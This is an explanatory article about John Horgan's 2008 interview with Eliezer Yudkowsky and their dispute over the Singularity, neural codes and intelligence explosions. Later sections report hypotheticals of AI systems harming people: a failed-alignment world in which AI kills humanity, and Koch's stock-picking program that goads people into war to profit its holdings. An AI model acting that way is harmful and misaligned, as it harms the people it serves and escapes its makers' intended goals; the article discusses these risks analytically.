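# John Horgan's 2008 Bloggingheads interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity

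## The conversation and how it came about

The American science journalist John Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), about the Singularity, a predicted break in history that smarter-than-human intelligence would bring about. The interview appeared on June 7, 2008, on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for recorded video conversations. Horgan had just attacked the idea in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the largest professional body for electrical engineers. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute to prepare for the Singularity. Horgan later wrote that the conversation had gone badly because he had misjudged what sort of person Yudkowsky was.

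### Horgan and Yudkowsky in 2008

Horgan made his name with his first book, *The End of Science*, whose central argument the science writer Carl Zimmer summarized in *From blogger to blogginghead* (2007) as the claim that "all the great scientific discoveries are behind us". Zimmer found a lot to ponder in the book but did not accept the argument. Horgan later wrote *The Undiscovered Mind*, about the sciences of the brain and mind, and kept a blog called "The Scientific Curmudgeon". He had also met sympathizers of the Singularity before. In *Rational Mysticism and TechnoHype* (2006), he discussed "transhumanist technohype" with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

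By May 2007 Horgan directed the Center for Science Writings at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, where he was looking into whether war might someday end. He talked about that work on a Scientific American podcast, *The Encyclopedia of Life; and the End of John Horgan's Pessimism*. The title plays on his reputation for gloom, though he was not gloomy about everything.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The radio show Big Picture Science introduced him as the institute's co-founder when it covered the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. He called himself an autodidact, and according to Horgan he never attended college.

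In September 2007, nine months before the interview, Yudkowsky explained his views on the American late-night radio program Coast to Coast AM, in an episode titled *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity*. According to the program notes, he used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of the first smarter-than-human intelligence. He doubted some forecasters' predictions that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030, arguing that people did not yet understand the mind well enough to build it. Horgan's essay in *Spectrum* would cite much the same gap in knowledge, so the two men began with more in common than their reputations suggested.

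### The *Spectrum* issue

*Spectrum* devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity because that year was the fifteenth anniversary of a famous essay by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and retired computer scientist. Harry Goldstein, who ran the *Spectrum* website, had noticed the anniversary, according to Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor. Zorpette told the story on *One Singular Sensation* (2008), a Scientific American podcast that he and Horgan recorded at that magazine's New York offices within days of the Bloggingheads episode. He described Vinge's essay as the manifesto behind the modern idea. The word is older than the essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that history seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity".

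The editors called the issue "The Rapture of the Geeks", with a subtitle about separating science from fiction. Its contributors were not all critics. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a June 3 post on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists a piece by Vinge on how to spot the Singularity's approach, contributions from neuroscientists such as Christof Koch, and a poster showing who was who in the field. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the economic consequences. In Zorpette's summary, brainpower is the main bottleneck in an advanced economy, so copying human-level minds cheaply would remove it and set off runaway growth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the brain is certainly a machine but left open whether it is a computer.

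Even so, the editors were plainly skeptical. When the podcast's host, Steve Mirsky, suggested that the point of the issue was that "all that stuff is garbage", Zorpette replied more mildly that they had "a lot of problems with a number of the scenarios".

In his lead article, Horgan argued that the brain is too complicated and too poorly understood for anyone to reproduce it soon. He called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Andrew Sullivan's widely read blog, The Dish, quoted that line in a post titled *The Singularity* on June 7, the day the interview came out.

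Horgan recalled on the podcast that he was working at *Spectrum* in 1984, when it ran a special issue full of predictions about expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. He had edited an article by the AI researcher Frederick Hayes-Roth, who expected computers to take over as doctors, lawyers, air traffic controllers and pilots, leaving people to work perhaps as psychotherapists. None of this had happened by 2008, and Horgan gave that as one reason for his skepticism about the Singularity.

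### Three meanings of one word

Mirsky also asked what was supposed to happen. Zorpette said that different people believed different things and offered a "smorgasbord". Machines would become far smarter than humans and start building their own successors. A human generation takes a couple of decades, but a machine generation might take a few days, so a hundred could pass in a year. Even at a gain of 5 percent per generation, a hundred generations would multiply ability about 130 times. The machines would become conscious somewhere along the way, though Zorpette admitted that no one really knew how. He said the believers expected all this in 20 or 30 years.

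Horgan then added brain chips, genetic enhancement and human-machine hybrids. He also included immortality, which he linked especially to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who had become the Singularity's best-known proponent. Mirsky added uploading, the transfer of a brain's contents to an artificial body.

In 2007, Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people were calling by the same name.

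Kurzweil's thesis, *accelerating change*, is that technology improves exponentially because it helps to make better technology. People tend to expect the future to continue in a straight line from their own past, but something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty. If the curve is regular enough, a forecaster can predict the date of superhuman AI by extending it.

Vinge's idea of an *event horizon* is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. It concerns the limits of prediction. Someone who could foresee every move of a much stronger chess player would be able to play just as well. By the same reasoning, people cannot predict what minds much smarter than their own will do, so detailed stories about life after such minds arrive deserve little trust.

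The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in the 1960s. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine good enough at it could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do the job better still. If each improvement makes another large enough one possible, a rapid series of improvements follows. The argument doesn't establish a date, because the series starts when a machine becomes skilled enough, whether that takes ten years or two hundred.

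A person can hold one of these views and reject the others, and in their bold forms they conflict. If Vinge is right, a forecaster can't extend today's trend line far beyond the arrival of superhuman AI and describe the world at the end of it. Such a forecaster also assumes that progress will continue at the old rate after AI takes over the inventing, which a believer in the intelligence explosion has reason to doubt.

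Zorpette's smorgasbord combined Good's mechanism with the trend-line forecasters' timetable. It also included claims about consciousness, immortality and brain chips, which none of the three ideas depends on. An interviewer who expected his guest to hold all of these views could easily spend an hour on things the guest did not believe.

### The episode of June 7

Bloggingheads.tv published "diavlogs", its name for recorded video conversations between two people in different places. As Zimmer described it in 2007, shortly before appearing on the site, each speaker looked into a computer camera while talking to the other by telephone, and the two spent an hour discussing whatever they liked. The site devoted Saturdays to science, and Horgan often shared the slot with another science writer, George Johnson. In the *Science Saturday* episode of January 4, 2008, Horgan and Johnson (2008) discussed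 their New Year's resolutions, a "soccer club theory of terrorism" and a softening of Horgan's pessimism about neuroscience. On the June podcast, however, Horgan said that a unified theory of how the brain makes a mind seemed "more distant than ever".

Zimmer recorded his 2007 episode on a Friday for viewing on Saturday, and Zimmer and Johnson (2008) did the same with *Science Saturday* that May. Horgan and Yudkowsky therefore probably spoke on Friday, June 6. The following account of their conversation is based on what Horgan and listeners wrote about it, not on the recording or a transcript.

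Yudkowsky announced the episode on June 7 in a short post, "Bloggingheads: Yudkowsky and Horgan", on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where he and Hanson both wrote. He was posting there almost every day, and that spring he wrote mostly about quantum mechanics. The announcement received 37 comments.

Horgan evidently brought the theme of his essay with him, since one commenter on Yudkowsky's blog referred to his charge that the Singularity "is just an apocalyptic religion". The commenter called Horgan "a sloppy thinker" but thought he "got the better of" Yudkowsky if the exchange was a contest over the credibility of AI research. The commenter found the charge of religion "particularly devastating in its own somewhat illogical way" and expected Yudkowsky to hear it again. Yudkowsky therefore needed an answer to it, the commenter argued, if he thought it important to persuade nonprofessionals before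 the event. This is one person's opinion, but it comes from a reader of the blog who thought Horgan's reasoning poor.

Another regular reader had a better experience. In *bhtv jaron lanier and yudkowsky*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's later diavlog with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, this reader reported that while listening to both that conversation and the one with Horgan, particular blog posts had "clicked into place" as answers or challenges to almost every claim. The reader partly credited Yudkowsky's replies during the diavlogs, since the effect was weaker in the reader's own conversations.

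The two reactions are compatible. Someone who had read months of Yudkowsky's posts could fill in the long argument behind a short spoken answer. Most viewers of a general science program had not read them, but could understand a comparison with the Rapture without any preparation.

Years later, Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky again, this time in writing, for *Scientific American*'s blog network. The piece, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, dates from 2015 or after, since the two discuss the film *Ex Machina*. Horgan wrote in his introduction that the 2008 interview "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil. He now said that Yudkowsky "is no one's follower".

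The mistake would have seriously weakened an interview, because objections to Kurzweil's timetable would not have refuted Yudkowsky's position. A disciple of Kurzweil has to defend the trend line and the dates that come from it, but Yudkowsky had told a radio audience the previous September that he doubted such dates. Horgan's explanation is incomplete, however, because the comparison with religion applies to anyone who expects a superhuman intelligence to remake the world, whatever that person thinks of Kurzweil. That comparison was the part of Horgan's attack that the first commenter thought had worked.

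In the written interview, Horgan asked how Yudkowsky's vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky replied with eleven points, the last of which was that "Singularity" had become "a suitcase word with too many mutually incompatible meanings" and that he had stopped using it.

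## Horgan's case against the Singularity, and the replies

Horgan set out his objections in three pieces over two years. *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), his lead article for *Spectrum*, relied mainly on neuroscience. *Ray Kurzweil's vision of a 'Singularity'* (2009), which *Newsweek* ran under the title "Science Cult", also cited the poor record of gene therapy and cancer treatment. *Singularity Schtick*, a June 2010 blog post for Scientific American, mostly attacked Kurzweil.

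Across these pieces, Horgan argues that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy or surpass it soon, that belief in the Singularity is religious, and that it distracts engineers and scientists from urgent problems. Yudkowsky's replies come from the written interview, which was published in 2016, eight years after the diavlog, and he may have answered differently in 2008.

### The neural code

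Horgan wrote in 2008 that a healthy adult brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and that one neuron can connect to as many as 100,000 others. These connections number in the quadrillions (a quadrillion is a one followed by 15 zeros) and change constantly.

Singularity enthusiasts estimated the brain's speed by assuming that each of its quadrillion connections handles ten electrical pulses, or spikes, per second. That gives ten quadrillion operations per second, and they concluded that a faster computer should be able to outthink the brain. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would reach that speed within a decade if current trends continued, and he reported that some already had in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his 2016 revision of the essay for Scientific American. But he objected that the brain may not compute with spikes alone. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose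 suspected that genetic and hormonal processes compute too, in which case the brain's speed could be many orders of magnitude higher.

A fast computer also needs the right program, and here Horgan brought in the neural code, the still unknown rules by which the activity of brain cells gives rise to perception, memory and thought. Researchers had several candidates:

- In a rate code, a neuron signals by how often it fires. The physiologist Edgar Adrian found the first example more than 70 years before the essay, when he pressed harder on touch neurons and they fired faster. Horgan thought this a crude way to send information, like talking by humming at different pitches.
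- In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes matters as well. The sequences 010101 and 100011 contain three spikes each, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal one. The biophysicist William Bialek calculated that timing would bring the brain's capacity close to the theoretical maximum.
- In a population code, the message lies in the joint activity of many neurons. Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research favored neurons firing in step, and in 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that such rhythms, at 40 cycles per second, play a key role in consciousness.
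- Single neurons may also carry a lot of meaning. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found cells in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton.

Koch told Horgan that there "may be no universal principle" behind neural codes, because brains invent new ones as they need them. The codes may even be unique to each person. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman said that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. In the 2016 version, Rose imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. He argues that the recording would not reveal what he felt, because his response depends on everything that has happened to him, including nearly being run over by a bus as a child.

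Horgan used neural prostheses, devices that replace lost functions of the nervous system, to gauge how much of the neural code anyone could read. By 2009 the only real success was the artificial cochlea, which had restored hearing to more than 100,000 people. Few blind people had tried artificial retinas, and most of them saw only bright spots. The *Spectrum* essay describes monkeys that Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had taught to move robotic arms through chips in their brains. Schwartz nevertheless said that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories. The electrodes require holes in the skull and carry a risk of infection, so they are a poor basis for a mass-market upgrade.

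Kurzweil argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied in 2010 that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that the first draft of the human genome had led to few medical advances in ten years. Although Kurzweil's figure limits how much information the genes contribute, it doesn't limit how long people will need to work out what that information does, and the slow medical progress gives some reason to expect that this will take a long time.

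Horgan was less sure than the essay suggests about how long cracking the neural code would take. In his answer to *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, the annual question Edge put to scientists and writers in January 2008, he was "cautiously optimistic" that researchers would crack it within a few decades, which is roughly Kurzweil's timetable. He expected the code to resemble quantum mechanics in its effects, giving people precise control over the brain without solving the mystery of consciousness.

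An early reply, Thinking as Hobby's blog post *IEEE on The Singularity*, appeared on June 4, 2008, three days before the diavlog. It praised Horgan's account of the codes but pointed out that scientists already understood some timing codes well. For example, a barn owl locates sounds by the tiny difference in when they reach its two ears, and its neurons preserve that difference in the timing of their spikes. The blogger thought the brain must work by regular principles, whether or not there was a universal one, and called it mere pessimism to assume that people could never understand them.

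### Aircraft and birds

In the 2016 interview, Horgan asked whether anyone could create a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all kinds of thinking, without knowing how brains work. Yudkowsky replied that they could, but only in the way that people can build airplanes without knowing how birds fly. Aircraft builders don't have to be experts on birds, but they do need some general idea of how wings push down air, which also helps them understand birds a little better.

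So Yudkowsky denied that the missing knowledge has to come from studying neurons, but he did not claim that engineers could do without understanding. His reply is consistent with the doubts he had voiced on the radio in 2007. He also told Horgan in 2016 that he did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience.

Whether this answers Horgan depends on the version of the Singularity. Uploading requires copying a particular person's brain in whatever detail turns out to matter. A defender could say that a brain can be copied without being deciphered, but whoever copies it must still know which features to record. If Rose is right that hormones and genes take part in the computation, nobody in 2008 knew what those features were. On the June 2008 Scientific American podcast, Horgan added that the mind might be software that runs only in the tissue where it evolved.

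Brain implants to raise intelligence face a similar difficulty, because a chip that improves a memory has to exchange signals with the cells that store it. Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that the first superhuman minds were unlikely to come from merging humans with machines. He drew a comparison with horses, saying that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a car would still be faster.

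The argument is much weaker against a machine that someone builds from scratch, though Horgan tried to extend it to that case. On the podcast he set consciousness aside and said that even the way a person recognizes a can of Coke is "profoundly mysterious". In the essay he quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who admitted that computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Both were fair reports of the state of knowledge in 2008. But programmers need to know how people recognize cats only if they want to copy the method, and engineers later trained programs to tell cats from dogs without deciphering the neural code.

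Some of the experts in the same issue of *Spectrum* also separated the two questions. Koch and Tononi (2008) thought that people would eventually create artificial consciousness, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios envisioned. They saw two ways to do this, copying the mammalian brain or evolving a machine, and believed that a conscious machine could do without emotion, language or long-term memory. Koch therefore supported Horgan on the neural code and on how far off this was, but not on whether it could happen.

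The aircraft comparison also has a weakness. Birds proved that heavy things can fly, and brains prove that matter can think, but neither fact shows when machines would do the same. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying in 2016 that no graph tracks progress toward the kind of AI he cared about, so it can't be "known to be near, nor known to be far". That counts equally against Kurzweil's dates and Horgan's confidence that nothing of the kind would happen soon.

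### The charge of religion

Horgan opened the *Spectrum* essay by admitting that the Singularity appealed to him. He was 54, with gray hair and a bad knee, and would have loved to believe that an escape from decay was coming. He built on that feeling to argue that the Singularity is a religious vision. Its believers expect what religions have promised, including eternal life, a transformed body or none, and a paradise in cyberspace. He argued that because the scientific evidence doesn't support these hopes, the belief must have another source, most likely a longing for transcendence, which he called "all too understandable". He borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. The rapture, in some Christian teaching, is the moment when Jesus carries the faithful off to heaven.

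His tone hardened later. In 2009 he wrote of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". In 2010 he noted that Kurzweil hoped to resurrect his dead father, and complained that *The New York Times* took the Singularity seriously because smart, accomplished people believed in it. He wrote that he knew smart Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He also began to wonder whether Kurzweil believed any of it or was just selling books and health supplements, which is a different accusation from being driven by religious longing.

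The theologian Cole-Turner, writing in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, compared Kurzweil's predictions with the end-time beliefs of popular Christian authors such as Hal Lindsey and asked how to explain the similarities. But the similarities can't establish that the predictions are false, so Horgan needed his argument from neuroscience. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, a response to the 2016 version of the essay, presents the religious label as following from the neuroscience: because each mind is too individual to extract from its brain, the Singularity is religion. Someone who thinks engineers can build AI without copying a brain has no reason to accept that conclusion.

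Yudkowsky replied more bluntly in 2016. He said Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people" and added, "This never works." He argued that whether an AI's attempt to improve itself would succeed on a large scale or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms, not on whether the people discussing it are escapists.

He illustrated the point with goblins in a closet. Yudkowsky thought the rational way to decide whether they exist was to open the closet and look, whereas many people think it rational to disbelieve in them because such beliefs are childish. Someone who looks will believe in goblins only if there are any, while someone who goes by what sounds childish will disbelieve either way. Nobody can look directly at a machine that doesn't exist yet, but Yudkowsky thought it possible to peek through the crack of the door by asking what else would be true of the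 world if self-improvement were bound to fizzle.

The carefully worded part of his reply is that escapism among believers "isn't strong evidence". Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability he had in mind, shows why. For a claim S and a piece of evidence E,

odds of S after seeing E = odds of S before × (probability of E if S is true ÷ probability of E if S is false).

Let E be the fact that some believers in the Singularity are escapists. The promise of eternal life will attract such people whether or not it is sound, so E is nearly as probable in one case as in the other, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, and the odds hardly change. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to religion in the interview. He said that Mormons learn to expect a burning sensation in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true, but that someone told to expect the feeling may well have it even if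 the book is false.

### When motives count

Motives matter when a forecast rests on the forecaster's word. Suppose a careful expert has a 90 percent chance of announcing that immortality is near if it is, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Hearing the announcement multiplies the odds that it is near by nine. If another expert badly wants to live forever and has a 90 percent chance of making the announcement in either case, hearing it doesn't change the odds.

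Horgan was right in 2010 that the prominence of Kurzweil's admirers was a poor reason to believe Kurzweil. But bias is only a reason to disregard someone's opinion. It isn't evidence that the opinion is wrong, and it doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check, such as Kurzweil's graphs. Forecasters' records are better evidence than their wishes, and Horgan had some evidence of that kind too. Minsky and Herbert Simon had predicted half a century earlier that computers would overtake human intelligence within a generation. Their failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to conclude that it will never happen.

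Skeptics have motives too, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubted that the Singularity was near, admitted in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Where Kurzweil saw steady progress, Aaronson saw a few fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed, and he thought emotions and experiences had colored his own view as much as Kurzweil's. Horgan had made his name by arguing that the great discoveries were over. Yudkowsky also offered a psychological explanation of his opponents in 2016, when he said he was struggling against "a sense of eternal normality", the feeling that the present civilization will last forever. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history, which would leave a lot of room for temperament to influence both sides.

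The charge of wishful thinking also fits Kurzweil better than it fits Yudkowsky in 2016, when he said that good outcomes would take hard work and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times. He had sounded more hopeful before the diavlog. According to Coast to Coast AM's notes from September 2007, he expected smarter-than-human AIs to be ethical. A change from hope to fear doesn't rule out the religious comparison, however, since religions have hells too. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduced a conversation about "singularities, raptures" with the case of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger of superintelligence. Because the religious comparison fits both the promise of paradise and the warning of extinction, it doesn't help much in judging whether either is likely.

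Aaron Saenz of the website Singularity Hub complained in 2010 that the Singularity needed better critics than Horgan. That is a fair judgment of Horgan's post of that year. Much of the post was about Kurzweil's celebrity admirers, his supplements and courses that cost up to $25,000, and almost none of it was about the idea that a machine might improve its own design. The complaint is less fair to Horgan's *Spectrum* essay, which attacked a premise that Kurzweil's version of the Singularity needs.

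Carl Zimmer called the *Newsweek* article "devastating", but he then went to a Singularity conference to see for himself, as he describes in *Brain Cuttings* (2011). He was tempted to dismiss everything he heard as "half-baked science fiction", but visited researchers instead. *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on Idle Words, is closer to the criticism Saenz found missing. It lists the premises that the argument for a dangerous intelligence explosion requires, the first being that thinking minds exist. Cegłowski opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the answer. Nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, which is one reason people argued about character instead.

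### More urgent problems

Horgan ended the *Spectrum* essay with a list of dangers: terrorism, nuclear proliferation, overpopulation, poverty, famine, environmental damage, climate change, resource depletion and AIDS. He wrote that engineers and scientists should be working on these instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". His premises are that the problems are grave, that technical people could help solve them, that work on the Singularity takes time away from helping, and that the Singularity is a fantasy.

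Few would dispute that the problems are grave or that engineers can help, but it is harder to establish how much the Singularity was drawing people away from them. Horgan did not estimate how many people it was diverting, and much of the research he described in the essay was meant for people who are deaf, blind or paralyzed. The blogger at Thinking as a Hobby found it insulting to suggest that trying to understand the brain and build thinking machines was a distraction from real problems.

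Horgan's complaint about priorities depends mostly on the assumption that the Singularity is a fantasy. If cheap, superhuman intelligence were possible, it would bear on nearly everything on the list. When the podcast's host suggested that enough brainpower might make up for a shortage of oil, Horgan agreed that resources would last longer. The complaint therefore relies on his other two arguments and can't add much support to them.

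Horgan put the complaint to Yudkowsky in 2016, this time naming climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered by describing two conceivable worlds. In one, work on AI safety is wasted, perhaps because superintelligence never arrives, the methods that control weak AIs also work on strong ones, or every sufficiently advanced mind turns out to be moral. The money his institute spent could then have bought mosquito nets against malaria. In the other, people fight malaria and limit carbon emissions but fail at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The children they saved from malaria grow up, and the AI kills them. Yudkowsky thought the second world was the probable one.

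Yudkowsky said that the only question was which world is more probable, but the decision needs more than that. Let *p* be the probability of the fatal world, *r* the share of that risk which early work could remove, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the good that the same effort would do elsewhere. The work is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Because *L* includes everyone alive, the work could be justified even if the fatal world is much less likely than the harmless one. But if nobody yet knows enough about future AI systems to do anything useful, *r* is close to zero and the work is wasted even in the fatal world. Horgan could have pressed this point, because his argument about how little we understand the mind suggests that 2008 or 2016 was too early to start. Yudkowsky answered that his institute was doing research which people 30 years later would "desperately wish had begun 30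 years earlier".

The reply also changes what the dispute is about. Horgan had accused believers of dreaming of paradise while the world faced urgent problems, and Yudkowsky was adding another problem to the list. One of Horgan's own sources shared Yudkowsky's worry. In *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, which Horgan wrote for Scientific American after the US election of November 2016, Koch imagines a stock-picking program that goads people into war because it holds shares in defense companies. Koch also told him that machines might eventually outsmart people and that this was "something to worry about". Horgan admitted that the future scared him too. He concluded that there were serious problems to solve and that brain implants, which Yudkowsky had never called the answer, would not solve them.

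## Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky gave Horgan his fullest answers in a later interview by email. *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016), a March 2 notice on the blog of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, describes that interview as recent. Yudkowsky had already made many of the same arguments in posts from 2007 and 2008, which often show what he believed when the two men first spoke.

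### Where he parted from Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky told Horgan that Moore's law can't predict when AI will arrive because "AI is a software problem". Better programs change how much a given chip can do, so no fixed amount of computing power marks the point where a machine starts to think. For details, he referred Horgan to his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which uses chess as an example. A modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern computer.

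Yudkowsky had once reasoned much as Kurzweil did. As a teenager in 1996, he supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that computers as smart as people take over the research. The first doubling after that would take two years, the next one year, and the next six months, with speed approaching infinity within four years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called this a beautiful illustration in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), but thought it too easy to attack and noted that Yudkowsky had distanced himself from it in 2008.

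By 2016 Yudkowsky didn't accept that change was accelerating. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. None of this counted against an intelligence explosion, because the only threshold he cared about was the one where AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He had no idea where that threshold was, except that it should not be far above the human level, since humans can do computer science.

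He also rejected the rest of Kurzweil's view, including human-machine mergers, good outcomes by default and the word "Singularity" itself. When Horgan asked whether he had a shot at becoming a "superintelligent cyborg", Yudkowsky objected to the "cyborg" part. Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it makes the story sound more plausible. In 1982, he said, experts at a forecasting congress gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland plus a complete break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to the break alone. By this rule, the Singularity that Horgan attacked in 2008, with its uploads, brain chips and eternal life, was no more likely than its least likely part. Yudkowsky himself said that "literal immortality seems hard", because living much beyond a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe.

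### How self-improvement could explode or fizzle

Yudkowsky gave Horgan a simple model of Good's idea. An AI improves itself by an amount *d*. Being smarter, it can now find a further improvement of size *k* × *d*, then one of size *k* × *k* × *d*, and so on. After *n* rounds the total gain is

*d* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹).

If *k* is less than 1, the total never exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *k*), however many rounds follow. If *k* is greater than 1, it grows without limit. With *d* = 10 in some unit of ability, the totals are:

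| Rounds | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |

If an AI's first improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later improvement is 0.8 times the size of the one before, its total gain never exceeds 50. If each is 1.2 times the size of the one before, the total passes 250 in the tenth round and keeps growing. Before the interview, in a 2007 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

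The model's most important assumption is that *k* stays constant. Suppose it starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.05 each round because the easiest improvements are made first. The gains rise for a few rounds and then shrink, and the total levels off at about 151. The early rounds alone would look like an explosion. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he told Horgan that *k* must stay above 1 for "a sufficiently extended regime".

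The model also doesn't include how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's 2013 report gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a few of the neutrons emerge late. If they had all emerged immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that improves by rewriting its own code could go through many rounds in the time another needs to build a chip factory, even if *k* is the same for both.

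According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, each round probably has a minimum duration. If each round then adds a fixed percentage, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, though perhaps a very fast one. The study also concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, which is a problem for any argument from past trends, including Yudkowsky's.

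### The evidence for *k* above 1

Yudkowsky's first example was computer chess, which he used to dispute the claim that human programmers can raise AI only to the human level. If that were generally true, he told Horgan, returns on chess hardware and software should have diminished past that level, "which we did not in fact observe".

The record supports him on this. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that programs passed the best human players in 2006, when Rybka reached a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the top-rated human. AI Impacts also found, in *Historic trends in chess AI*, that progress was largely regular from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reported in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that by July 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest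 rating any human had ever reached.

But Thompson and his co-authors found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 242 points, so steady progress required exponentially more computing. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gives this pattern, linear returns on exponential investment, as the main argument for a fizzle.

Part of the difficulty is the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so 242 points multiply the odds of winning by about four. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength measured in odds follows a power law in computing power. Ten times the computing multiplies the odds by only about four, but that is much better than adding a fixed amount. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can say exactly what an improvement 1.2 times as large as the last one would be.

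Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, offer a way to get closer to *k*. Let *A* be a program's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs for a given level of play, and *I* the research effort that goes into it. They use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ.

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, *I* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up only if λ ÷ β is greater than 1. For the chess program Stockfish, their estimate of this ratio was 0.825, so a Stockfish that could do its own research would improve more and more slowly. The estimate is uncertain, partly because it is unclear whose work to count as chess research. *GATE*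 (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a ratio of about 1.25 from the same team's work on several kinds of software. Chess is therefore poor evidence for an explosion, though it is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level.

Yudkowsky's next example was human evolution. Population genetics shows that a mutation with a very small benefit won't spread through a whole species, so the changes that made human ancestors smarter must have kept bringing large enough benefits to spread. The extra intelligence also didn't require an exponentially bigger brain, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. His 2013 report adds an argument based on the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If more thinking had stopped being worth the energy, more efficient brain circuits would have let the brain shrink and do the same work with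 less energy, but the brain grew.

This makes it hard to believe that every step up in intelligence must take ten times as much effort as the last. It is weaker evidence about *k*, because natural selection improved brains rather than brains redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky inferred that if steady pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with intelligence should produce accelerating gains. That follows only if the difficulty of AI engineering rises no faster than the difficulty of evolution's task did, and he conceded in 2013 that the two difficulty curves are almost certainly different. Humans may also owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and a species can gain that advantage only once. Yudkowsky replied that humanity might be just 1 percent of the way past this threshold, because AIs could copy whole skills to one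 another and people can't.

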